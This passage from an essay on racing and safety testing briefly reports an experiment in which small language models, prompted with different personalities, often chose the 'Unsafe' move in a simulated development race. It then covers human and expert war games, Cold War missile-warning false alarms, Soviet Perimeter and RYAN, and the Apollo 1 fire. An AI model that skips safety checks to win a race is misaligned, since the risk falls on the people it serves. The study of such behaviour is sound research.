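It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues ran their detailed comprehension test on a different model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those that required updating the state of the race after a move. Stronger models may do much better, but a series of sensible-looking moves does not prove it.

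For races with three, four and five players, the researchers used only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time as the number of players rose, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither shows the steady decline in safety that Armstrong's model predicts when more teams compete. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 55 per cent of the time with two players, but the researchers did not run a matched two-player comparison. The larger races also had different payoffs in each round and longer prompts, so they are a poor test of how an extra rival affects safety.

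These races show that a player's position can be a misleading explanation for its choices. With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of its moves when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 per cent when it was last. With a bolder personality, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last, probably because the copies most inclined to play Unsafe had already moved into the lead.

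### How much this tells us about states

The human players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time, but the rules reward Unsafe in every round, so we can infer very little from that rate about how often governments would skip tests. Comparisons within the game are more useful, especially the response to a rival's last move. Even that response may not carry over to governments, because players saw every choice their rival made and the rival's accumulated risk, while a government rarely knows which trials the other side has cut.

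The stakes were also tiny. The prize was worth £2, and players who finished received a separate £2 fee whether or not they suffered a setback. Some people may take more risks with such small sums than a cabinet would take in a war.

In the experiment, a player's recklessness could ruin only that player, whereas an accidental war would harm both sides. If Ann's recklessness could ruin Ben as well, she might ignore his losses and hurry more, as the companies do in Gan's model. But Ben could no longer escape harm by losing the race, so both might have more reason to hold back. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

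Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, studied a game in which two players earned money over several rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The better-armed player could then pay to strike, which destroyed nearly all of the other's ability to earn. A balance of power helped keep the peace, and deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's stocks of weapons. The finding about hidden stocks complicates the case for openness, but the harm in this game came from deliberate attacks, so the finding has more to do with deterrence than with testing.

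States also decide through groups of officials who argue. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies and can all lose. The three facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. In most sessions, companies advanced faster than governments could regulate them. But the facilitators had helped design the game, and they used their own judgement to decide how safe an advanced system turned out to be. They had filled in records for only 17 sessions. In at least 25 of the 43 sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Researchers can use the sessions to find possibilities that a two-choice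 game leaves out, but not to measure how much racing changes behaviour.

A war game with 214 national security experts comes closer to a controlled test of officials. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, divided them into 48 teams that advised the American president during an imagined crisis near Taiwan. Each team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither detectably affected the teams' choices. In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The researchers then varied whether China tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo, which did affect the teams' choices.

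The experts behaved similarly to the online players, who seemed to respond to a rival's move but not to the difference between a 60 and a 90 per cent maximum risk. This suggests that poor test scores might not restrain a government in a crisis. However, with only 48 teams, the war game could easily have missed a moderate effect. The teams were also deciding how to use a weapon that the United States already had, rather than whether to finish testing one.

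## American and Soviet missile warning systems, 1960 to 1983

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so both superpowers built networks of radars, satellites and computers to detect one automatically. Officers in the warning centres had minutes to decide whether to believe a computer's report of a nuclear attack. Both networks produced false alarms. A false alarm is most dangerous to a country that plans to launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear missiles on sensor evidence alone, before any enemy warhead has landed.

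### Radar and the rising Moon

The United States built its warning system first. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead across the Arctic. Within three years the US Air Force had a warning radar working at Thule in Greenland. It sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. A missile from the Soviet Union would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and a computer would use the two sightings to calculate its path and likely target. The result went to the headquarters of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado.

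On 5 October 1960, days after the radar station at Thule began operating, NORAD's displays showed a massive attack. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) says they gave it a certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. Its designers had expected echoes from up to about 3,000 miles away, but it was powerful enough to pick up one from the Moon, almost 240,000 miles away. That echo took about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent out dozens more pulses. The computer matched the echo to one of these later pulses, which made the Moon appear much closer than it was.

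NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York at the United Nations, so an attack made little sense, and NORAD treated the warning as false. Engineers then made the system reject echoes from the Moon. This account rests mainly on officers' recollections and press reports, and I know of no published inquiry like those that followed the later American alarms. A longer trial before the Thule station joined the warning network would probably have exposed the fault, since the Moon rises often. The Air Force hurried because it feared the missiles the radar was supposed to detect, not because a rival radar was about to overtake its own.

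The Soviet Union began building its own warning radars in 1963 and 1964, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). The armed forces accepted the first two, on the Kola peninsula and in Latvia, in August 1970. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russian nuclear forces, infers from the radars' positions that they served mainly to alert Moscow's missile defences.

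The curve of the Earth hides a missile from ground radars until it is well on its way. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet radars could give the leadership at most 15 minutes of warning, and that satellites watching the launch sites might extend this to 30.

### Two ways to watch a launch

A warning satellite carries a telescope that detects the infrared radiation, or heat, from a rocket's exhaust. The American satellites, called the Defense Support Program (DSP), first went into orbit in 1970. They differed from the Soviet satellites, called Oko ("eye"), in the following main ways.

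| | American DSP | Soviet Oko, as of 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit | Circular, 36,000 km above the equator | Elongated, from about 600 km to 39,700 km |
| Time each satellite can watch the rival's missile fields | All day | About six hours a day |
| Background to the exhaust | The Earth's surface and clouds | Black space beyond the Earth's edge |
| Launches covered | From land and sea | From missile fields in the United States |

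A DSP satellite orbits the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same point on the equator. It looks down at the Earth, so its sensors and computers must distinguish a missile's plume from sunlit ground and cloud. An Oko satellite orbited twice a day and spent most of its time near the highest point of its orbit. From there it viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on, at an angle of less than about 12 degrees, and a rising rocket soon appeared against cold, dark space, where a simpler sensor could detect it.

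Each Oko satellite could see the American missile fields for six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four. The designers planned for nine, partly to allow for failures and partly to have several watching at once, because direct sunlight or reflections from clouds might blind one of them. They therefore knew that sunlight was a problem long before the alarm of 1983. With seven working satellites, the number Podvig gives for September 1983, an average of 1.75 could see the missile fields at any moment, and for part of each day only one could.

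Podvig thinks the Soviet Union chose its orbit partly because it lacked sensors good enough to look down, the reason writers often give, but that other reasons mattered about as much. The Soviet military did not require the system to detect missiles from submarines, because it thought those missiles, fired alone, were no serious threat to its own. A satellite fixed above the equator where it could watch America would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet soil. The Americans could put ground stations in allied countries, and the Soviet Union could not or would not. Early Soviet satellites lasted only about two years, so the more expensive launches to equatorial orbit were poor value.

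These differences make it hard to call Oko a copy. RussianSpaceWeb's *US-K and US-KMO constellations* traces the project to 1965, when the leaders of Soviet air defence asked a design bureau for proposals, and describes it as parallel to the American one. By then the United States had been testing infrared satellites in lower orbits for about five years, which may have given Soviet engineers some encouragement. But neither Podvig nor the participants' memoirs suggest that they worked from an American design. They were reacting to American missiles and designed their own system to warn of them.

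In the edge-on view, light from the satellite's target passes through a long stretch of air. The designers counted on this air to absorb most reflected sunlight, as it normally does, but high clouds lie above most of it. When the Sun is low and almost directly beyond these clouds, they can also reflect its light forward, as a wet road does at sunset, and the flash can look like a rocket to an infrared sensor.

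### From draft design to combat duty

In 1972 Soviet industry presented a draft design for a complete warning system. Satellites and over-the-horizon radars would detect a launch within minutes. These radars bounce their signals off the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles in the upper atmosphere. Ordinary radars would later detect the warheads. Because the radars and satellites worked on different physical principles, the same disturbance was unlikely to cause false readings in both.

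The first test satellite went up that September, and 12 more followed by the end of the decade. Only seven of the 13 worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. These charges destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers stopped fitting them in 1983.

The military nevertheless accepted the system for limited service in 1978, when no more than two satellites were working at once. Podvig suspects that only the ground control centre began operating. Until 1981 the satellites flew along paths from which they could not see the American missile fields, and they probably watched test launches from California instead. Controllers moved them into position early that year. By mid-1982 seven were working, and in December the armed forces formally accepted the system for combat duty, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet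 and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*.

The program was more rushed than its ten years of flights suggest. The full system had observed real missile fields for less than two years, and for much of that time it had too few satellites. The Sun, a cloud bank and a satellite line up only briefly and at certain seasons, so the trials had few chances to reveal the problem that caused the 1983 false alarm. Rare coincidences like this are usually found in checks made after a system is deployed.

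The best account by a participant is from Yuri Votintsev, the general who commanded Soviet missile and space defence from 1967 to the mid-1980s. *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"; Поздеев [Pozdeev], 2019) collects his memoirs and those of his colleagues. Votintsev recalled that, as engineers refined the Oko satellite system, nobody fully understood the disturbances that occurred when a satellite crossed from sunlight into the Earth's shadow. He also says that the designers brought Oko up to its required standard by the mid-1980s, which implies that it fell short when it entered service. Podvig's 2002 history likewise reports repeated satellite failures and software problems before and after 1982.

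So the armed forces accepted a system they knew was unreliable, though the evidence does not show that they knew about the specific software fault behind the 1983 alarm. Forden and colleagues report that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty that night, believed flawed hardware had been rushed into service. He had a motive to believe this, because he felt that investigators were trying to blame him. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article hostile to Petrov, quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, as saying that the satellites were still in trial operation and were not yet part of the nuclear chain of command. Lata's account is hard to reconcile with the system's formal acceptance in December 1982, but it supports the view that the system was immature.

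These accounts are less clear about who pressed for acceptance. A former commander in Pozdeev's collection says the Communist Party's Central Committee and the government set the deadlines for such projects, but none of the accounts names anyone who forced Oko's acceptance over objections.

Votintsev does describe such pressure over another part of the network, the over-the-horizon radars, but he resisted it. In this case the follower acted on the results of its operational tests, even though it had spent 600 million roubles on a prototype and two stations, one of them near Chernobyl. A commission under Votintsev had backed the plan after the prototype tracked Soviet missiles in middle latitudes. He later called this a mistake, because signals to America had to cross the far more disturbed ionosphere near the pole. Between 1977 and 1981 his testers checked the stations against real American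 launches. He also insisted on recalibrating a mathematical model that had given encouraging results. The recalibrated model gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of detecting a single missile and a 40 to 50 per cent chance of detecting a small group, although a mass launch was almost certain to be detected. Votintsev refused to accept the stations for service, despite pressure from all sides, including the government's Military-Industrial Commission. The designers had to take back the Chernobyl station for further work.

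### The night of 26 September 1983

Relations between the superpowers were very bad in September 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Air-defence controllers had mistaken it for an American reconnaissance aircraft. The Soviet leadership also feared a surprise nuclear attack.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in charge of the Oko control centre at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow. The Oko satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit and watching Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana. The Sun lay almost exactly on the line from the satellite through the base. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over Malmstrom reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. They inferred this from the geometry and call it a guess, but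 it fits the official finding.

The computer reported one launch, then four more over the next few minutes, and raised its warning from a launch to a missile attack. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and programs and found nothing wrong. The operators watching the satellite's visual picture could not see any missiles. Petrov then reported to the higher command centre that the alarm was false.

He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, did not expect one out of the blue, and knew the new system was unreliable. According to a case study by Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, the computer also rated its warning as having the highest possible reliability, which made him more suspicious because he did not think the system could justify that rating. He put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50. Chatham House adds that readings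 from other satellites agreed with the warning. If so, the cause was more complicated than a reflection visible from only one direction.

The accounts also differ on whether the alarm left the building. Votintsev says that Petrov never passed the false information to the main warning centre. Podvig believes that the computer sent it automatically all the way up to the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed. Petrov's recollection that officers were telephoning him for more information supports Podvig's account. However, PIR Center points out that Petrov was not always consistent in interviews, sometimes saying that the visual operators helped him decide and sometimes that the rules forbade him to use their reports.

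A high-level commission, with Votintsev as one of its two deputy chairmen, investigated the incident. It reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Votintsev wrote that the program was unfinished and could not cope with such conditions, although he dated the incident to July. He also wrote that the defence minister accepted the findings and punished no one.

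Another memoir in Pozdeev's collection shows how hard it was to learn from such a fault. A colonel who represented the ministry ordering the system recalls three days and nights of argument, with the commander trying to clear his crews of the blame that the designers wanted to put on them. The colonel argued that the false signal had come as the satellite's view crossed the line between day and night, and that engineers should collect data on such crossings to train the software. Votintsev eventually agreed. The memoir may describe a different incident, because Votintsev chaired that commission himself.

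In 1984 the Soviet Union added a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic. It had the same type of sensor and the same edge-on view, so sunlight could blind it too. But this seldom happened at the same moment as it did to a satellite viewing America from another direction. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out reflections. In 1979 the government had ordered a successor that could look down at the Earth, but the first did not fly until 1991.

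### Would the Soviet Union have fired?

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) says he did, and adds that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated for an American attack. This assumes that Soviet forces were ready to launch on warning, which Podvig disputes in a commentary for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022).

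According to Podvig, the Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. A government commission recommended building silos strong enough for many missiles to survive an attack, then retaliating with those that remained. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force. Soviet radars had no forward sites like Greenland, so they gave too little time for a decision, and satellites would not add much. In the early 1980s the armed forces began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but the procedure still required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch.

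Podvig reconstructs the procedure as follows. An alarm went from the satellite centre to the headquarters of the warning army, then to the headquarters of the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If officers at the General Staff believed it, they would set up a conference call with the top political and military leaders, who could together issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the channels that would carry one, but did not itself launch anything. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions, and the leaders could still decide not to respond. The preliminary command also gave certain powers, through a system called Perimeter, to a reserve command post in case the leadership was killed.

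On this account, Petrov's silence could at worst have led to a preliminary command. Podvig thinks even that was unlikely, because three higher levels of command also had a chance to recognise the error. There is also no evidence that the General Staff considered acting. Podvig still praises Petrov, who did not know how the higher levels would react, for having the courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud of leaving people out of the assessment.

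Votintsev was more pessimistic, writing that the mistake could have led the leadership to order a strike on the United States. His opinion deserves weight because he commanded the forces concerned. But he used the Russian term for the strike that Podvig translates as "launch under attack", so the two men may disagree more about whether frightened leaders would have followed the procedure than about what it was.

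Podvig's account seems stronger to me because it describes a chain of command and a physical block on launching, while the popular version rests mostly on the assumption that an alarm would lead to a launch. But the evidence for Podvig's account is limited. He says that almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available and that he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Even if the missiles had stayed in their silos, a preliminary command would have removed a safeguard in a very tense month. The downing of the airliner shows that Soviet forces could attack without proof when procedure did not require them to wait for it.

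Russia's published doctrine has since become more ambiguous. The 2020 version mentioned nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch, and a 2024 amendment extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the old procedure probably survives, because Russia's geography has not changed and the doctrine's wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing.

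### American computers, 1979 and 1980

By the late 1970s the United States could compare warnings from satellites and radars, and its forces could launch before enemy warheads arrived. American officials usually described this as an option for the president, not a fixed plan. The two most serious alarms of the period came from the computers that combined and relayed the warnings, while the sensors were working properly.

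On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the nuclear bomber and missile force showed a large Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and after about six minutes concluded that the alarm was false. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. NORAD had no separate test facility, so it had been testing software on computers connected to that system. It then built one elsewhere in Colorado Springs for about $16 million.

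Early on 3 June 1980, displays again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD kept the equipment running in the same configuration to find the fault, and three days later the equipment produced another false alarm. Engineers traced the fault to a failed 46-cent computer chip in a device that sent messages to the other command posts.

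The design of NORAD's test messages made a small failure dangerous. NORAD continually tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same form as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When a computer chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with other digits, including twos. The messages lacked the routine checks that commercial systems already used to catch corrupted data. NORAD later added such checks and changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled a warning.

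Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1980 and concluded that it had worked as a whole, because people had recognised the machines' errors before anyone took an irreversible step. They also counted 147 alarms in 18 months serious enough for officers to assess whether they might be an attack. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, was harsher in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981). It criticised years of poor management and a decision to make NORAD use a standard family of military computers that did not suit its work. That decision had more to do with procurement policy than with any Soviet advance.

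### Was the follower's system less reliable?

Oko was clearly worse equipment than its American counterpart. It came into full service about a decade later, lost satellites at a high rate, and could not detect missiles launched from the sea. These shortcomings mostly meant that it might miss a launch. The numbers are not enough to determine whether it also raised more false alarms.

The American figure of 147 comes from a congressional inquiry with access to official records. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a page on GlobalSecurity.org, lists only seven Soviet incidents from 1978 to 1983, but it cites no sources and is surely incomplete. Podvig reports that false alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. Nobody outside Russia can calculate a Soviet rate to compare with the American one.

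Several Soviet and American false alarms happened because people or computers mistook tests for real attacks. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a simulated Chinese attack to impress a visiting Party official, without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979 a Soviet computer treated a practice missile path as real. In November 1979 NORAD mistook simulated data for a real attack. This kind of mistake can happen when a test program is not kept separate enough from a live system, even without an arms race or inferior technology.

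Other Soviet errors do suggest scarce resources. According to the GlobalSecurity.org list, in July 1978 a computer reported a Chinese test as an attack on the Soviet Union because programmers had stored a simplified border to save memory. The computer corrected itself after 25 seconds. If the story is true, the programmers faced a problem like that of the builders of the hypothetical Tesmari battery, who had to use weaker components.

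None of the false alarms on either side is known to have killed anyone, but they affected the two countries' forces differently. American aircraft took off or started their engines in 1979 and 1980, while Podvig found no sign that the Soviet alarms of 1978, 1979 or 1983 set the retaliation procedure in motion. Commanders could reverse the American precautions, which protected bombers that would have been easy targets on the ground. But a rival that detected these precautions might have taken them for preparations to attack, so a false alarm in one country could endanger both.

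Soviet officers also expected their system to fail. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on alert, and staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. This distrust probably made Oko's defects less dangerous in 1983. But it would have been a poor safeguard in a real attack, and every improvement to the system was likely to weaken that distrust.

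## Soviet plans to automate nuclear retaliation

The Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before firing back made false alarms less dangerous, but it worked only if someone survived to give the order. Soviet planners feared that a sudden American strike would kill their leaders, or cut them off from the missiles, before they could act. Their solution was Perimeter, a backup system for sending launch orders. Soviet designers also proposed a machine that would fire the whole arsenal by itself, but the best evidence is that the armed forces turned it down. Popular accounts, which call Perimeter the "Dead Hand", describe it as that fully automatic machine.

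### The fear of losing the leadership

*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) records interviews with former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers. One of them, the weapons tester A. S. Kalashnikov, had calculated that only 2 per cent of the silos that survived an all-out attack would be able to fire. Two Soviet research institutes put the figure at 6 and 10 per cent. The rest would be unable to fire because orders would not reach them. Kalashnikov had told the General Staff that the United States had eight fully protected command centres and the Soviet Union had none.

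Probably no more than three Soviet political leaders could authorise a launch, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret American review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015. After a warning, they might have at most ten minutes to confer and decide. Three ailing party leaders died in office between November 1982 and March 1985. In late 1983 the United States began to deploy the Pershing II missile in West Germany. Its range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put the range at 2,500 kilometres, and the Soviets calculated that it could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning.

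Soviet work on automation began before the first Pershing missiles arrived, though the missiles may have strengthened the case for it in the 1980s. A Soviet general dated the new command system to 1977, six years before their arrival.

### Rockets that carry an order

The Americans had moved first. In September 1961 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, asked for a way to reach its forces if an attack destroyed its command posts. Engineers put two radio transmitters on a rocket in place of a warhead. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* explains that the rocket would climb very high and broadcast launch orders for up to 30 minutes to every bomber and ground-based unit in its line of sight. Three launch sites in Nebraska entered service in July 1963, just over thirteen months after the first test flight,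 according to FAS's *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)*. They were a stopgap until October 1967, when the permanent version entered service on Minuteman II missiles in Missouri.

Perimeter also used rockets to transmit launch orders. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on strategic arms to the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines that each Soviet command missile stood near a cluster of silos and was heavily protected against blast and electrical damage. From near space, it would transmit a launch order to the missiles in that cluster. Podvig adds that the signal went directly to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between. The American rockets sent their message to crews, so the Soviet Union had removed people from a step where the Americans kept them. The staff who ignored the false alert order of the mid-1970s could not have stopped an order from Perimeter.

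Varfolomei Korobushin, the general responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, came closest to admitting that the Soviet Union had copied an American system. He told Hines that the Americans had flying command posts that used a recording of the president's voice to order launches, and that in 1977 the Soviet Union developed "a similar but better system". Korobushin called the American system L-492. The project number of the Minuteman command rockets was 494L, according to TWZ's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes When Nothing Else Was Left*, so he may have confused the aircraft with the rockets. Either way, he was describing a reaction to an American system, though Soviet engineers could have borrowed the idea without seeing the design.

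The Soviets tested their command missiles on 13 November 1984. According to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an R-36M intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites monitored the launch, but it attracted little attention. Kataev remembered the command missiles as operational by the early 1980s. If he was right, they entered service before this test, though there may have been earlier ones. Full operational testing was impossible because no peacetime trial could include a nuclear attack and the loss of the leadership.

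### What had to happen before a launch

In Podvig's reconstruction, the top leaders first had to issue the preliminary command, which authorised a reserve command post to act in their place. Before issuing a launch order for the command rockets to carry, the post's crew had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

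Explosions and silence from Moscow were therefore not enough to authorize the reserve post to fire. If a strike killed the leaders before they issued the preliminary command, the post had no authority to launch. Podvig thinks the leaders could have issued the command fairly readily on warning of an attack, because it did not itself launch anything.

Much of this account comes from a book by Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet missile forces, rather than from published orders. The crew's role is the least certain part. Perimeter is usually thought to have had a human in the loop, meaning that it could not launch without a person's approval. But Podvig says outsiders don't know how much freedom the crew had once the other conditions were met. Officers ordered to launch in those circumstances would have been a weaker safeguard than officers free to judge for themselves.

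### The automatic version

In the fully automatic version, sensors would have replaced that crew. Viktor Surikov, who worked on its design, told Hines that his team had planned to detect seismic shock, light and radiation, and to launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Kataev described a system that a leader in Moscow would unblock in a grave crisis, after which sensors at each command missile would trigger its launch.

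The main documentary evidence is a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes his complaint that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received adequate attention. The top command would activate the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The notification mattered because a threat of automatic retaliation can deter only an enemy who knows about it. Belyakov's paper shows that the idea had a senior supporter in 1985 and had made little progress, but it is not evidence of what happened later.

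Historians depend on witnesses who contradict one another about whether the Soviet Union adopted an automatic system. Surikov said that his institute's director and a Central Committee secretary approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Yet Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that an automatic system was in place, that nobody would need to push a button, and that the system stayed off except in a crisis.

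Korobushin may have been describing the working rockets and the proposed sensors as one system. Surikov's account seems more reliable because he was admitting that his own project had failed, and it fits Belyakov's complaint. Podvig also concludes that the command system never operated automatically. The dispute has continued in Russia, where a former chief of staff of the missile forces has called Perimeter the Dead Hand. The blog Russian Defense Policy notes that he did not mention sensors, and that others say designers considered them but never built them in.

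### Why the last step did not follow

None of these witnesses gives Akhromeev's reasons, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The simplest explanation is that Perimeter had already solved most of the problem, because a crew in a protected post could act after the leaders died. Sensors would have helped mainly if the crew died or refused to act, and they would have added the risk that an earthquake or an electrical fault could start a nuclear war during a crisis. The American reply would have destroyed the Soviet Union too.

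Speed also mattered less than in most races, because Soviet planners wanted to be certain of hitting a fairly small number of targets with whatever weapons survived an attack. According to one document that Podvig cites, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers were expected to survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Yarynich and another Russian source told *Wired* that Perimeter was designed to restrain Soviet leaders, according to an extract in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when a warning was ambiguous. This is plausible, but people who worked on such a system have an interest in presenting it as a safety device.

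The military's refusal was unusual. Hines found that the arms industry usually prevailed in decisions about what to build. Kataev recalled a defence minister accepting dozens of missiles that the army did not need so that a factory could keep its workers. Surplus missiles mainly wasted money, whereas an automatic trigger would have taken the launch decision away from officers. Akhromeev therefore had an institutional reason to refuse, as well as a safety reason. The American command rockets also had no automatic trigger for him to match.

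### A computer model of the danger

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, tried to automate the judgement of whether the United States was likely to attack. Its computer model, RYAN, entered use in 1979. The name comes from the Russian for a nuclear missile attack, and the American review calls it VRYAN, adding the word for "surprise". The KGB had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model.

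According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data. Its makers reportedly chose the kinds of factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date, and state planners supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce and currency reserves.

The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to that. The KGB's experts considered the country safe at 60 and preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, they would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45. The review also repeats a claim, with the source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of falling below 40. But the review found no evidence that the Politburo had based any war plans on the score.

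The model measured strength, which its makers took as a guide to intentions. They assumed that the United States might be tempted to strike if it had decisive superiority, so a weak Soviet economy could raise the apparent danger even if nothing had changed in the United States. The United States had been far ahead in long-range missiles in 1961 and did not attack, which gave reason to doubt the assumption. The board suspected that the numbers still appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

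In 1981 KGB chief Yuri Andropov told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war, and RYAN grew into a worldwide search for signs of these preparations. Moscow asked its London station to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices, and to report blood drives. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing.

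The London officers who worked on RYAN did not believe that an attack was imminent, but they sent the reports Moscow wanted. When one forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised it as especially interesting. The station also cabled news of a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper, describing it as "of strategic importance". The station usually did not name its sources, so Moscow could not easily tell secret intelligence from press reports. The reports added to the alarm in Moscow, which led headquarters to request more of them.

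An example with invented numbers shows how large the bias could be. Suppose each of ten independent warning signs appears in half of all peaceful months and in nine-tenths of the months before a war. Each sign that is present should then multiply the odds of war by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each that is absent should multiply them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). If five signs are present and five absent, the odds should fall to about 1/165 of what they were. An analyst who receives only the five alarming reports, and does not allow for the missing ones, will instead multiply the odds by about 19. The fortnightly reports could in principle have corrected this, but the London office often failed to send them.

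### How close the war scare came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later found that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and Soviet commanders suspended most flights for a week, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. The board concluded that the Soviet fear was genuine and that some forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a strike disguised as an exercise. It acknowledged that American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war, and that the depth of the fear was hard to judge.

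In 1984, however, American intelligence agencies had told President Reagan that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their warnings were propaganda. The board considered this much too confident. A CIA study, *A Cold War Conundrum*, likewise found the fears closer to genuine than to propaganda, while the editors at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, think they were both. Kataev's memories support the view that the fear was real. He told Hines that his department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

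Historians disagree more sharply about how close the two sides came to war. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, some consider November 1983 the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others consider it much less dramatic. Newly opened East German files include KGB papers on RYAN, but they have not settled the question because most do not deal with Able Archer. The evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid is stronger than the evidence that they nearly acted on that fear. The board could not say how much RYAN influenced them.

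## The Moon race and the supersonic airliner

The races to reach the Moon and to build a supersonic airliner left a clearer record of how haste affected testing than the nuclear systems of the Cold War did. Nobody used those systems in a nuclear war, so nobody knows how well most of them would have worked. Spacecraft and airliners go straight into use, and after a fatal accident investigators can often establish which test the makers skipped.

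### The Apollo 1 fire

The Soviet Union led the early space race. In 1961 President Kennedy responded to its successes by setting the goal of landing an American on the Moon before the end of the decade. By 1967 the United States was ahead. NASA had flown ten Gemini missions since the last Soviet crew went up in March 1965, and it planned to launch the first Apollo crew that February.

On 27 January Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the countdown in their sealed capsule, on top of an unfuelled rocket, when a fire broke out. All three died within minutes.

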